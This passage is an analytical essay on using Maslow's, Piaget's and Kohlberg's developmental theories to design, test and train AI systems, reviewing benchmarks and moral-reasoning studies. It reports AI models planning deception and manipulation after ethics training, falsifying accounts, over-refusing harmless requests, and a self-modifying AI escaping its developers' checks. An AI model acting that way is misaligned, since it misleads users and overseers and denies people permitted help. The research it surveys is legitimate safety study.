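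The top of the hierarchy is even harder to satisfy. Maslow called man "a perpetually wanting animal" because when one need is met, another emerges. Self-actualization has no obvious point at which a person has had enough. The highest level in Yang's version is self-upgrade, so a robot that has met its safety, energy, task and team needs would turn to improving itself, which many people who worry about AI would prefer it not to do.

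Designers can keep Maslow's idea that needs can be satisfied without keeping the rest of his hierarchy. A thermostat stops heating a room at the right temperature, and Hull's drive-reduction theory gave Yan and colleagues a workable formula for hunger. Ranking needs as Maslow did adds nothing to satisfaction, and in a machine with needs of its own, it adds the risk that those needs will come before ours. Yang's later agents have no needs they can satisfy, because they maximise a weighted sum that increases with every monster they kill.

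## Piaget's stages as a plan for growing a mind

Some AI researchers took an order of learning from Jean Piaget, much as roboticists took an order of needs from Maslow. Piaget, a Swiss psychologist whose studies of children founded research on how thinking develops, proposed that a child's thinking passes through four stages. If a machine has to pass through similar stages, its developers can raise it gradually and check that it is ready before each step, which sounds much safer than switching on a finished adult mind.

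### Four stages and a glass of water

In Piaget's best-known experiment, an adult fills two identical glasses to the same level, and a child agrees that they hold the same amount. The adult then pours one of them into a taller, narrower glass and asks whether either glass now has more. Suppose the original glass has a base of 40 square centimetres and the water is 6 centimetres deep. In a glass with half that base, the same water will be 12 centimetres deep. How a child deals with this depends on the stage:

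- In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about two, infants learn by looking, grasping and crawling. They can splash the water but can't think about its quantity.
- In the preoperational stage, from two to about six, children can use words and mental images but don't coordinate them logically. They see that the water is higher and say there is more of it.
- In the concrete operational stage, from six to adolescence, children say that the amounts are equal, perhaps because one could pour the water back. Piaget called this understanding conservation.
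- In the formal operational stage, from adolescence, people can reason about hypothetical cases. They can work out that halving the base doubles the depth without seeing any water.

In Piaget's theory, the stages come in a fixed order and nobody can skip one. Piaget also thought each stage was a general way of thinking, so a child who had reached the concrete stage should show it on many different tasks. That would be convenient for engineers, who could determine the level of a whole mind with a few tests.

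Later research has challenged Piaget's conclusion, drawn from watching babies search, that they don't grasp that hidden objects still exist until they are at least eight months old. A baby may fail to search only because it can't yet plan the movement. In experiments that began in 1985, Renée Baillargeon and colleagues instead measured how long babies looked. The babies watched a screen tilt backwards and hide a box. They looked longer if the screen then kept going through the space where the box should have stopped it, as did some babies of three and a half months in a later version. Critics have suggested simpler reasons for the longer looks, such as the screen's greater movement, and psychologists still disagree about how much the babies understood.

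Children also progress unevenly. They usually learn that spreading out a row of counters doesn't change the number before they learn that squashing a ball of clay doesn't change its weight, although both seem to need the same reasoning. Piaget called such gaps *décalage*, but they don't fit well with general stages. The social setting also matters. In 1974, James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson found that many more young children said the number of counters was unchanged if a "naughty" teddy bear had disturbed the row than if the experimenter had. A child may assume that an adult who rearranges something and repeats a question wants a new answer.

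The order of Piaget's stages is more reliable within a single line of skills than across a whole mind. It would be surprising if a child could calculate the depth of water in an imaginary glass before understanding that pouring water doesn't change how much there is. But the same child may reason at a different level about weight or about other people.

### From Turing's child machine to Novamente

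The idea of educating a machine like a child arose independently of Piaget's stages. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that programmers simulate a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then teach it. He hoped that a child's brain would contain little mechanism and many blank sheets, making it easier to program. He didn't know whether the teaching should start with something abstract, like chess, or with good sense organs and English lessons, and he thought people should try both.

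Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who ran the company Novamente, chose to start with the senses and used Piaget's theory to plan the rest. *Stages of Cognitive Development in Uncertain-Logic-Based AI Systems* (Goertzel and Bugaj, 2006) describes four stages for the company's AI system, which controlled a body in a simulated world. The paper defines each stage by both what the system could do and how it managed its own reasoning.

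The second half of that definition needs some explanation. Novamente reasoned by combining beliefs that it held with varying degrees of confidence. There are 499,500 ways to pair up 1,000 beliefs, and each conclusion adds another belief, so the system could never try every combination. It needed a way to choose which inferences to make, which Goertzel and Bugaj call inference control. The last column of this table gives the ethical stages they added in 2008:

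| Stage | What the system can do | How it controls inference | Ethical stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantile | Recognise objects and act on them | Simple built-in rules | Pre-ethical |
| Concrete | Conserve quantities, classify things, understand other minds to some extent | Rules that adapt to experience with similar problems | Conventional |
| Formal | Form and test hypotheses | Inference control becomes something it can study in the abstract | Mature |
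| Reflexive | Examine the foundations of its own thinking | It can change its own internal structure | Enlightened |

In the water task, an infantile system might have a built-in rule to compare whatever it can see, so it would compare the heights. A concrete system might remember that thinking about the pouring helped when the material was sand, and try that again with water. A formal system could learn, as a general rule, to look for a quantity that stays the same when something changes shape. A reflexive system could rewrite the software that chooses its inferences.

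These stages serve as a plan for what programmers should build next, as well as a set of labels. The plan depends on Piaget less than it appears to, because the order in the third column is partly a matter of logic. A system can't study its own methods of reasoning until it has some. But the claim that every system must understand that pouring water into a different glass doesn't change its amount before it can test hypotheses comes from child psychology. Goertzel and Bugaj had already adjusted Piaget's stages. Their concrete stage includes most of his preoperational stage, and their reflexive stage goes beyond his last.

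In a talk on Novamente, Goertzel (2007) said it was important to work through the stages methodically and "be sure the system has really mastered each stage" before going on. The system was then still at the infantile stage, and Goertzel thought that with more funding a fully functional artificial infant was about a year away. The approach is appealing for safety because the most dangerous power, a reflexive AI's ability to completely modify its own mind, comes last, so developers would have three earlier stages in which to notice that something was wrong.

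### Ethics in the same order

Goertzel and Bugaj presented their ethical stages at a workshop of the AGI-08 conference. They combined Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning with Carol Gilligan's work on empathy and tied the result to their cognitive stages. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) sets out the scheme in full. A pre-ethical system has some empathy but shows no consistent concern for others. A conventional system appreciates the Golden Rule and the idea of law and order. A mature system works its principles into a coherent whole and uses reason to decide when to follow its empathy. An enlightened system gives up moral certainty, judges case by case and feels compassion for all sentient beings.

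The practical advice is to match the teaching to the AI's stage. Goertzel and Pitt think a lecture on the nature of justice will do little for an AI that hasn't yet learned to share with its peers, because it has no experience to connect the lecture to. In their plan, human players teach AI characters inside a game, rewarding or correcting them and explaining why. The teachers also have to follow their own principles. In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, Bugaj and Goertzel worry that an AI that learns by imitation will pick up human hypocrisy along with human ethics.

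This argument has some merit. A language model can discuss justice at length, and the models that falsified the accounts in Lu and colleagues' experiment could presumably have explained what is wrong with fraud. Goertzel and Pitt would say that such knowledge is ungrounded. But nobody has shown that lessons in sharing would have stopped the models from falsifying the accounts, and Goertzel and Pitt's project hadn't got far enough to try such lessons. In 2012 their game characters had goals such as keeping up their energy and seeking company, which the designers had not chosen with friendliness in mind.

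It is also strange to want a powerful machine to reach the highest ethical stage. An enlightened system is open to changing its deepest ethical beliefs and takes a flexible approach to civil disobedience. These may be admirable qualities in a person, but a reflexive AI can also rewrite itself, so its developers could no longer count on anything they had taught it. Goertzel and Pitt seem to recognize this problem, since elsewhere in the paper they recommend giving AI systems relatively stable top-level goals and keeping the early steps of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. They don't claim that any of this guarantees good behaviour.

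Holding a system at one stage until it passes an ethics test also conflicts with what Bugaj and Goertzel say about freedom. They warn that rigid limits on an AI's growth could produce something like a malicious teenager rebelling against its parents. A system at the infantile stage presumably wouldn't mind waiting, but one at the formal stage that kept failing the test might, just when its developers most needed to hold it back.

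### A roadmap without an order

Piaget's stages play a smaller part in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which came out of a 2009 workshop and had Goertzel among its twelve authors. The paper charts possible milestones for AI, from preschool activities to reading at school and learning unfamiliar video games. One axis of the chart shows Piaget's stages, and the other shows ideas from Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who emphasised what children learn from other people and from tools such as books.

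*AGI Preschool* (Bugaj and Goertzel, 2009) proposes a preschool where a robot or simulated character would move between a table of blocks, a circle of chairs for conversation, a place to play with balls and a place to act out roles. Researchers could save work by using the many tests that psychologists have already developed for young children, but they would first have to check whether the tests measure the same abilities in robots as in children.

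Adams and colleagues concluded that a roadmap didn't need to put abilities in any order. Some researchers began with perception and movement, while those who used logic preferred to begin with language and inference, so a fixed order would have favoured one group. Adams and colleagues also mention that some abilities develop gradually rather than in stages, such as short-term memory, which improves steadily through early childhood. They therefore kept Piaget's stages only as a convenient way to arrange a chart. Leaving the order open was probably right, although they did so largely to avoid conflict between research groups.

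### Models that reached the top first

Language models were solving problems in algebra and law while they still had trouble with pictures of objects disappearing behind other objects. Anyone who expects machines to develop through Piaget's stages would predict the reverse order, with the abilities of a small child coming before abstract reasoning.

In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 230 models on 12 abilities that they assigned to Piaget's stages. Their benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 multiple-choice questions about images and videos. In a test of object permanence, for instance, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. The researchers rotated the answer options so that a model couldn't gain by favouring one position.

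These are the average scores for people and two of the stronger models, counting each ability in a stage equally:

| Stage | People | GPT-4o | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor (5 abilities) | 83.8% | 70.5% | 69.8% |
| Concrete operational (4) | 86.1% | 57.3% | 71.1% |
| Formal operational (3) | 87.2% | 86.5% | 90.3% |

The models matched people on the supposedly advanced abilities and fell well behind on the others. The gap was especially large for object permanence, where o1 scored 57% and people 88%, and for perspective-taking (seeing a scene from someone else's position), where o1 scored 55% and people 92%. Scores on seven of the nine lower-stage abilities rose significantly less with model size than scores on the formal abilities did, and scores on perspective-taking fell. A model's scores on permanence, continuity and spatial understanding were also only weakly related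 to its scores at higher stages, which would be surprising if the lower abilities supported the higher ones.

Part of this result depends on how Li and colleagues sorted the abilities. They put tool use in the formal stage, and GPT-4o and o1 both scored above 95% on it. But Adams and colleagues list simple tool use among the milestones of Piaget's first stage, the sensorimotor stage, before age two. Choosing the right tool in a multiple-choice question is also very different from picking one up and using it. Moving tool use to that stage would weaken the pattern, though the low scores on permanence and perspective would remain.

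Some models also don't fit the pattern. QVQ-72B-Preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 83% on perspective-taking and only 31% on understanding intentions, almost the reverse of GPT-4o. Several other reasoning models had similar scores. These scores may be unreliable, because they are hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that reasoning models did worse at perspective-taking than comparable models without extra reasoning.

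A correct answer can mislead too, because the models were trained on text about Piaget. To test for this, Li and colleagues altered 45 questions so that the wording stayed the same but the right answer was reversed. In the water task, for example, one could spill some of the water during the pouring. A model that has learned to answer "the same amount" whenever it is shown two glasses would get the original right and the altered version wrong. Many models made this kind of error, including some of the largest. People do about equally well on both versions, but almost none of the models did.

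### Comparisons with children in 2026

More recent tests have compared models directly with children. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 visual puzzles that need little language, such as following a line through a tangle or counting stacked blocks when some are hidden. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 14.2%. No model got more than 20.5% of the block-counting questions right, while the adults got all of them right.

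Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to four groups of 20 children, aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini scored between the three- and six-year-olds. These comparisons are rough, since there were few puzzles and all the children came from one school. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models turn pictures into something like a verbal description and lose detail on the way, which would be a problem with seeing rather than a missing stage of thought. For example, one model traced a line through a maze in words ("continues down, runs along the bottom") and ended up on a different line after a crossing.

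*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany on six tasks, using tests that psychologists had already checked for reliability. Two of the commercial models, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made no mistakes on the maths questions in one of the main analyses. But every model was close to chance at mental rotation, which involves identifying which of two shapes is a rotated copy of a third and which is a mirror image.

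Tan and colleagues found that tasks that were harder for children tended to be harder for models too, and that this tendency was stronger in the better models. Smaller models made mistakes in maths and sentence comprehension that resembled those of less able children. But the order of difficulty differed for some tasks. Compared with the models, children were better at addition and worse at fractions. Children also found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, while the models found flat shapes harder. The models struggled with some abstract tasks as well, including matrix puzzles, in which they had to find a pattern in a grid of images.

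Neither study includes models released in the second half of 2026, and these gaps may already be closing. Even if newer models pass every test, they will have learned fractions before they could reliably rotate a shape, which contradicts Piaget's order.

This doesn't refute Piaget's account of children, who have bodies and spend years handling objects before they can read. Language models begin with text that adults wrote for other adults, which is full of arguments and calculations but seldom mentions that a ball hidden under a cup is still there. The material a learner starts with seems to strongly affect what it masters first. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) provides a way to investigate this, using tasks from developmental psychology to test small language models trained on material such as parents' conversations with their children. If those models learned in a more childlike order, the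 training material would be a likely reason.

### Testing a system before giving it more power

The reversed order matters for safety because it undermines the checks the stages were supposed to provide. Goertzel's plan put self-modification in the last stage, so developers whose system still failed the infant tests could assume self-modification was a long way off. But a model that can't rotate a shape may be able to write software, including software for training AI. Bugaj and Goertzel themselves pointed out that an AI with no access to its own code could learn to program and rewrite the code indirectly, with the same tools people use.

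Goertzel could reply that language models show what goes wrong when developers skip the lower stages. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that missing core knowledge may explain why models fail when small details of a task change. They found that models with better scores on most of the 12 abilities also did better on other benchmarks. But stronger models tend to be better at most things, so this doesn't show that one ability supports another. A better test would be to train a model on object permanence and perspective and see whether its more advanced reasoning became more reliable.

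Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, doubts that current AI is the kind of thing that grows up. She is known for the view that children learn as scientists do, by forming and revising theories. This view keeps Piaget's idea that children build their own understanding but doesn't depend on his general stages. In the essay *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (The Humanist Review, 2026), Gopnik discusses AI through stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. The John Templeton Foundation quotes her as saying that the golem story, in which a clay creature comes to life and escapes its maker's control, is "not the correct story" about current systems.

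Gopnik had already compared AI to stone soup in a talk at an AI conference, *The Golem vs. Stone Soup* (2024). In the folk tale, a visitor promises to make soup from a stone, and the villagers supply everything that gives it flavour. In AI, the learning algorithm is the stone, and people supply the writing and the feedback. If that is right, there is no reason to expect a language model to go through childhood stages, since its abilities come from many adults at once. The comparison is less reassuring about agents that act over long periods, because a system built from people's writing and feedback can still do harm.

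People continue to propose developmental plans for safe AI. In a recent forum post, one builder described running two simulated neural networks of the same design on random noise for 100 hours before giving them any text. One network also got weak nudges meant to represent ethical principles. The builder then compared the networks' internal activity as they processed the same text, and reported that the parts labelled as thinking differed while the parts labelled as emotion drifted together. This doesn't show whether the nudged network would behave better, and with only one network of each kind, the differences could be due to chance. The builder has since proposed a more useful experiment, which would train a small language model with and without the early phase, give both versions the same training on human feedback, and compare the results.

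That kind of comparison would also test whether Piaget's order is useful for training. Engineers could teach one copy of a system to track hidden objects, then to conserve quantities, then to test hypotheses. They could teach a second copy the same material in reverse and a third in random order. If the first copy learned faster or made fewer mistakes on new problems than the others, that would be evidence for using the order, whether or not children follow it.

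Testing a system before giving it more power is also a good rule, and it doesn't require a theory of stages. The test should concern the specific power being granted. Before an AI gets permission to change its own training code, for example, its developers need to know what it does with such code in a closed environment and whether it tries to weaken the checks on its behaviour. They can't learn this by asking it Piaget's question about whether pouring water into a taller glass changes the amount.

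## Kohlberg's moral stages as a test and a training target for language models

Lawrence Kohlberg began studying moral reasoning in 1958 as a graduate student at the University of Chicago, extending Piaget's work on children's moral judgment into adulthood. His six stages were one source of the ethical stages that Goertzel planned for AI. Some researchers now give language models moral dilemmas and work out which of Kohlberg's stages the answers belong to, and at least one has trained models to answer at the top stage.

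### Six stages and a stolen drug

In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that his wife will die without. Its inventor charges far more than it costs to make, and Heinz can't raise the money.

Kohlberg cared less about the answer than about the reasons for it. People can argue for or against the theft at every stage:

| Level | Stage | What matters most | A reason to steal | A reason not to |
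|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | 1 | Avoiding punishment | People will blame him if she dies | He will go to prison |
| Pre-conventional | 2 | One's own interests, fair exchange | He needs her and wants her back | A prison sentence is too high a price for him |
| Conventional | 3 | Approval and good relationships | A good husband would do it | His family would be ashamed of him |
| Conventional | 4 | Law, duty and social order | He took on a duty to her when they married | Laws mean nothing if desperate people can ignore them |
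| Post-conventional | 5 | Individual rights, rules a society could agree on | The right to life comes before the right to property | The inventor has rights too, and there are fair ways to change a bad law |
| Post-conventional | 6 | Universal principles a person has adopted | Every life has equal worth, so he should do it even for a stranger | Other patients may need the same dose, and their lives count equally |

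Kohlberg thought that people go through the stages in this order without skipping any, although many never reach the last two. He also thought that each stage deals with moral problems better than the one before. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) contrasts this with classifications that don't rank one kind of moral reasoning above another, such as the distinction between judging an act by its consequences and judging it by rules. A ranking is useful to anyone who wants to grade a model's moral reasoning or improve it.

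Stage 6 has always been the most doubtful stage. Kohlberg found so few people who consistently reasoned at that level that he eventually dropped it from his scoring manual.

### Objections from psychologists

Carol Gilligan, a psychologist who had worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that his scale undervalues care for particular people. Kohlberg had based it on interviews with boys. Gilligan described an eleven-year-old girl, Amy, who thought Heinz shouldn't steal the drug but should borrow the money or talk to the inventor. She worried about what would happen to his wife if he went to prison. Kohlberg's scale places such an answer below one that weighs life against property, though Amy's answer may be more useful advice.

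Later reviews found little difference between men's and women's average scores, which weakens the charge that the scale is biased against women. Gilligan also objected that the scale ranks rights above care, and equal scores don't justify that ranking.

Critics also object that the scale favours individualistic cultures. In 1985, John Snarey reviewed studies from many countries and found the lower stages nearly everywhere, but little post-conventional reasoning in traditional village communities. It seems more likely that the upper stages describe a particular political philosophy, which graduates of Western universities have studied and the villagers haven't, than that the villagers are less morally mature.

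The third problem is that people don't always do what they say is right. Kohlberg accepted this, and held that good moral reasoning is necessary for ethical behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. In 2001, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt went further and argued that people usually judge by intuition and find their reasons afterwards. If Haidt is right, a person's stage mostly describes how they justify their judgments.

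### The Defining Issues Test

Kohlberg's method required long interviews and trained scorers. In the 1970s, the psychologist James Rest developed a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test, that is much quicker to score. Respondents read a dilemma and say what the person in it should do. They then rate the importance of 12 considerations and rank the top four. Most considerations correspond to one of Kohlberg's stages. A few are meaningless, and someone who rates these highly is probably not answering seriously.

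The usual result is the P-score, which measures how much weight a person gives to Stages 5 and 6. A consideration from either stage earns four points if the respondent ranks it first, three if second, two if third and one if fourth. The scorer adds up the points and multiplies by ten. Suppose someone ranks these considerations for the Heinz dilemma:

| Rank | Consideration | Stage | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
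| 1 | Whether the right to life outweighs the right to property | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | Whether a loving husband would steal for his wife | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | Whether society can allow people to break the law | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | Which principles should govern how all people treat one another | 6 | 1 |

The P-score is 10 × (4 + 1) = 50. If this person had ranked the loving husband first and the right to life second, the score would have been 10 × (3 + 1) = 40. The full test averages the scores for several dilemmas.

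Someone who ranked the considerations for the Heinz dilemma at random would score 25 on average. Three of the 12 considerations belong to Stages 5 and 6, so each of the four ranks has a one in four chance of going to one of them, which gives an expected score of 10 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × ¼ = 25.

*Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) describes two other scores that researchers report. The "maintaining norms" score covers Stage 4, and the "personal interests" score combines Stages 2 and 3. A person who worries about a marriage therefore gets the same label as one who worries only about himself, which is close to Gilligan's complaint.

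In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023), Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues gave the test to seven language models. They used five of Rest's dilemmas and wrote four new ones, which couldn't have been in the models' training data. In one of the new dilemmas, a teacher can rent a house in a strictly vegetarian neighbourhood only if he keeps his meat-eating secret. The researchers presented each dilemma in 48 versions, varying the order of the considerations and the possible decisions.

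GPT-4 had the highest average, 55.68, which falls within the range of 53 to 63 that earlier surveys had found among graduate students. Those surveys had also found scores of about 20 in junior high school, 30 in senior high school, and 40 to 46 among college students and average adults. Tanmay and colleagues placed five of the other models in this last group. *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023) also reported a brief trial of a simplified version of the test, in which ChatGPT's reasoning seemed comparable to that of undergraduates.

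The seventh model, GPT-3, averaged 29.84. Random ranking would have given 30.56 across the nine dilemmas, and GPT-3 often just chose the first, third, fifth and seventh considerations on the list. Senior high school students also score about 30, so an average in that range doesn't necessarily come from moral reasoning.

The higher scores also depend on which dilemmas are included. Every model did badly on a dilemma about whether to report an escaped prisoner who has since led an exemplary life. When the researchers left it out, GPT-4's average rose to 58.81, and the first version of ChatGPT reached 56.44, which is also a graduate student's score. Removing one dilemma out of nine was therefore enough to move a model from one human group to another. Tanmay and colleagues advise against taking the numbers at face value.

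### Thirteen models answer in their own words

Choosing a good argument from a list is easier than producing one. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to write answers to six classic dilemmas. Besides Heinz, these included an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, and the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five. The researchers posed each dilemma directly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. They collected three answers per prompt from each model, more than 600 in total.

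Three other language models, GPT-4, a Claude Sonnet model and Llama-3, acted as judges. Each read the answers, assigned a stage to every one and explained why. They agreed closely, with average stages of 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35. The overall distribution was very different from the one usually found in people:

| Stage | Answers from models | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
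| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

The human figures are rough estimates from earlier research, since no people answered these questions for the study. The figures for the models are also slightly inconsistent, as the percentages imply an average stage of about 5.1, while the averages for the 13 models come to about 5.4. Either way, the models wrote mainly at stages that few adults reach. Even the smallest, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17, and asking for a philosopher's answer raised the average only from 5.20 to 5.61.

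Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They suggest that the models have learned to talk like mature moral reasoners without going through the development that such talk reflects in people. Their evidence includes the small variation between dilemmas, with average stages that ranged only from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. They infer that the models weren't responding to the particular problem at all.

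That goes too far, because a stage is a coarse label, and two Stage 5 answers can weigh entirely different facts. The models do differ from people, who shift between stages from one dilemma to the next. But Kohlberg thought of a stage as a general way of thinking, and he would have expected a mature reasoner to be fairly consistent.

The models usually recommended actions that suited their arguments. More worryingly, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-80B and some others often gave Stage 5 or 6 arguments for actions that the researchers associated with Stage 3 or 4. For example, a model might write that life outweighs property and then advise Heinz to obey the law. The mismatch was smallest in two large models with extra training in reasoning.

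An answer that argues for one thing and recommends another is a bad answer, whether or not Kohlberg was right. But in his theory an action by itself has no stage. Heinz could decide not to steal the drug for a Stage 5 reason, such as respect for fairly made laws. So some of these mismatches may be reasonable arguments for an action that the researchers classified as conventional. The "action" was also only a written recommendation, so although the study shows inconsistency in the models' writing, we can't infer from it how they would act.

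### How training could produce a high stage

Language models' training data includes a great deal of writing about these dilemmas. Neuman and colleagues found that all six models they tested recognised the trolley problem and cited the literature on it. Asked about their own moral reasoning, all six described it as more sophisticated than a typical person's. Prior exposure like this can make the test much less informative, as it would have if Kohlberg's interview subjects had read his scoring manual first.

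Developers then train chatbots on people's preferences between answers. An answer about dignity, rights and fairness to everyone sounds more thoughtful than "he'd go to prison", so people probably prefer it. Training on those preferences makes a model more likely to use such language on any moral question, even if the same considerations don't influence what it does elsewhere. The three judges in Kasat and colleagues' study had similar training and may have favoured the same style, which could also explain why they agreed so well.

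Some evidence suggests that style matters. Kasat and colleagues found that models whose answers had denser wording and more complex sentences tended to get higher stages. They also report that Qwen3-30B Coder, a model specialised for programming, used fewer moral terms and had lower stage scores, which would support their explanation. But its average stage was 5.33, higher than GPT-4o's 5.22 and the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of similar size. Training on moral questions may therefore explain a model's vocabulary better than it explains its stage.

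Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the cause, and that their argument may be circular because developers train models to value roughly what Kohlberg's top stages describe. One could test the influence of style by rewriting each answer in plainer or grander language without changing the argument. If the judges then assigned a different stage, they would be scoring the style. One could also ask a model to answer as a frightened child or a strict police officer, to see whether its stage changes. A model that can write at any stage on request doesn't have a stage in the way a person does, though it may have a usual tone.

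Hiroki Fukui, a psychiatrist who has treated sex offenders for twenty years, has seen a similar problem in his patients. Some learn to describe their distorted thinking and their victims' feelings perfectly but go on behaving as before. Clinicians treat this as a warning sign. In *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026), Fukui ran over 600 simulated conversations in which ten AI agents faced growing social pressure. Agents that repeated more of the wording of their ethical instructions didn't clearly deliberate more, judge more consistently or pay more attention to one another as individuals. The comparison used only 24 averages, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Fukui also measured deliberation by counting phrases such as "another option would be", which a model can also learn to repeat.

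### Testing moral competence without stages

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that tested the ethics of language models. All but one had models give verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference standard such as crowd workers' opinions. Thirty-three had models give reasons, but none checked whether a model's verdict depended on the reasons it gave. Nearly all the papers also used short, tidy stories in which the morally important facts were already picked out. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%.

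One proposal is to test for moral competence without assuming that every hard question has a right answer. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls's point that reasonable people disagree about morality. Under this proposal, a competent model should reach verdicts within the range that reasonable people accept and have good reasons that support them. It should also treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable.

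Suppose a model handles a landlord's email. Among a hundred routine messages, a tenant mentions that her heating has failed and she has a newborn baby. The researchers would first test whether the model picks out this message as more important than the others without a hint. They would then ask it what the landlord should do and why. If the model gives the baby as a reason the repair is especially urgent, they could send the same message without the baby. If it rates the repair as equally urgent, the baby probably wasn't the reason for its first answer.

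This test doesn't require a theory of moral growth. An argument based on care could pass as easily as one based on rights, and Amy would presumably do well. The disadvantage is that somebody has to decide which verdicts are reasonable, and people will disagree about that too. Only ten of the 69 papers had tried to judge whether verdicts were reasonable.

Lazar's later essay, *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), reports his group's early results from such tests. In written cases, models were better than people, including philosophers, at finding the morally relevant facts, and distracting material hardly affected the models. So the better models do more than imitate the sound of moral reasoning, at least when analysing written cases. Lazar distinguishes this from the ability to act on moral reasons, which his group has studied less.

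The models did worse when their judgments had to be consistent with one another. Lazar's group wrote sets of seven statements in which a good or bad feature, such as the number of people an action would help, steadily increased. They asked the models to choose between each statement and various alternatives. The more people an action helps, the more often a model should choose it over the same alternative. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this test, compared with 10% for a model not yet trained as an assistant.

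Lazar's group also tested how models respond when a user wants help getting around an absurd or unjust rule and nobody would be harmed. OpenAI's GPT models refused these requests at nearly the same high rate as requests they should have refused. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the two somewhat better, while Grok helped with many requests it should have refused. Defending a rule simply because it is a rule resembles Kohlberg's Stage 4, yet the two OpenAI models in Kasat and colleagues' study averaged above Stage 5 in their essays. The two studies used different questions and possibly different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. But refusing a user is an action, and in that respect it is better evidence about conduct than an essay on Heinz.

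### Vertical Moral Growth

Taichiro Endo of Tokyo Gakugei University uses Kohlberg's scale to train models as well as to measure them. In *Developmental Support Approach to AI's Autonomous Growth* (2025), Endo calls an increase in knowledge and skill horizontal growth, and an improvement in perspective vertical growth. He argues that horizontal growth won't make an AI ethical, but that an AI with a sufficiently mature perspective should put cooperation ahead of protecting itself and gaining power. He says that fewer than 1% of adults have reached that perspective.

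Endo later named the method Vertical Moral Growth. It produces its training examples in four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes 50 moral dilemmas in Japanese, on subjects such as environmental justice and conflicts between law and conscience. An expert in human development checks them.
2. The model answers each dilemma in its usual way.
3. The model grades its own answer on Kohlberg's scale. This step is for reflection, and the training doesn't use the grades.
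4. The model rewrites the answer to express Stage 6 reasoning, and experts check the result.

Endo first fine-tunes the model on the 50 rewritten answers. He then uses direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of answers to the same question and trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. In each pair, the preferred answer is the Stage 6 version and the other is the model's original.

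The 2025 report compared GPT-4o before training, after the first part of training and after both parts. It found that the fully trained version reached Stage 6. *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment* (Endo, 2026) extended the work to two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models, and compared each with itself before training. Two expert reviewers graded the answers to 20 new dilemmas.

To measure deception, Endo wrote 40 prompts that gave the model a character to play who could deceive people to protect itself or gain power. The prompts asked for such things as a plan to "eliminate human interference". Two reviewers counted an answer as deceptive if it went along with the request by planning deception or manipulation, and as non-deceptive if the model refused or turned the request into something ethical.

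| Model | Average stage before training | Average stage after | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in Japanese | 4.7 | 6.0 | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, in English | 4.9 | 6.0 | 22.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 5.1 | 5.6 | 87.5% |
| Llama3-3B | 5.0 | 5.8 | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.8 | 5.7 | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.5 | 5.8 | 50.0% |

In Japanese, GPT-4o gave deceptive answers to 25 of the 40 prompts before training and five afterwards, which is the 80% reduction that Endo reports in the paper's summary. In English, the number fell from 18 to nine. With so few prompts, the English result is less certain. Under the statistical test that Endo used for the Japanese result, chance alone would produce so large a difference in English about 6% of the time.

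The other models learned to write at nearly the same stage, but they didn't become safer. Endo says that the Llama models resisted the change in behaviour. An earlier conference abstract, *Vertical Moral Growth* (2025), had instead reported "catastrophic forgetting" in the larger Llama model, meaning that it lost old abilities as it learned new ones. Deceptive answers rose from nine to 15 in the larger Qwen3 model and from 16 to 20 in the smaller one. Endo calls this the most alarming result and argues that these models had learned to use ethical language to justify manipulation. But these increases could easily be due to chance, as Endo partly acknowledges. The clearer finding is that models which all wrote close to Stage 6 gave deceptive answers anywhere from 12.5% to 87.5% of the time.

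### What else could explain the improvement

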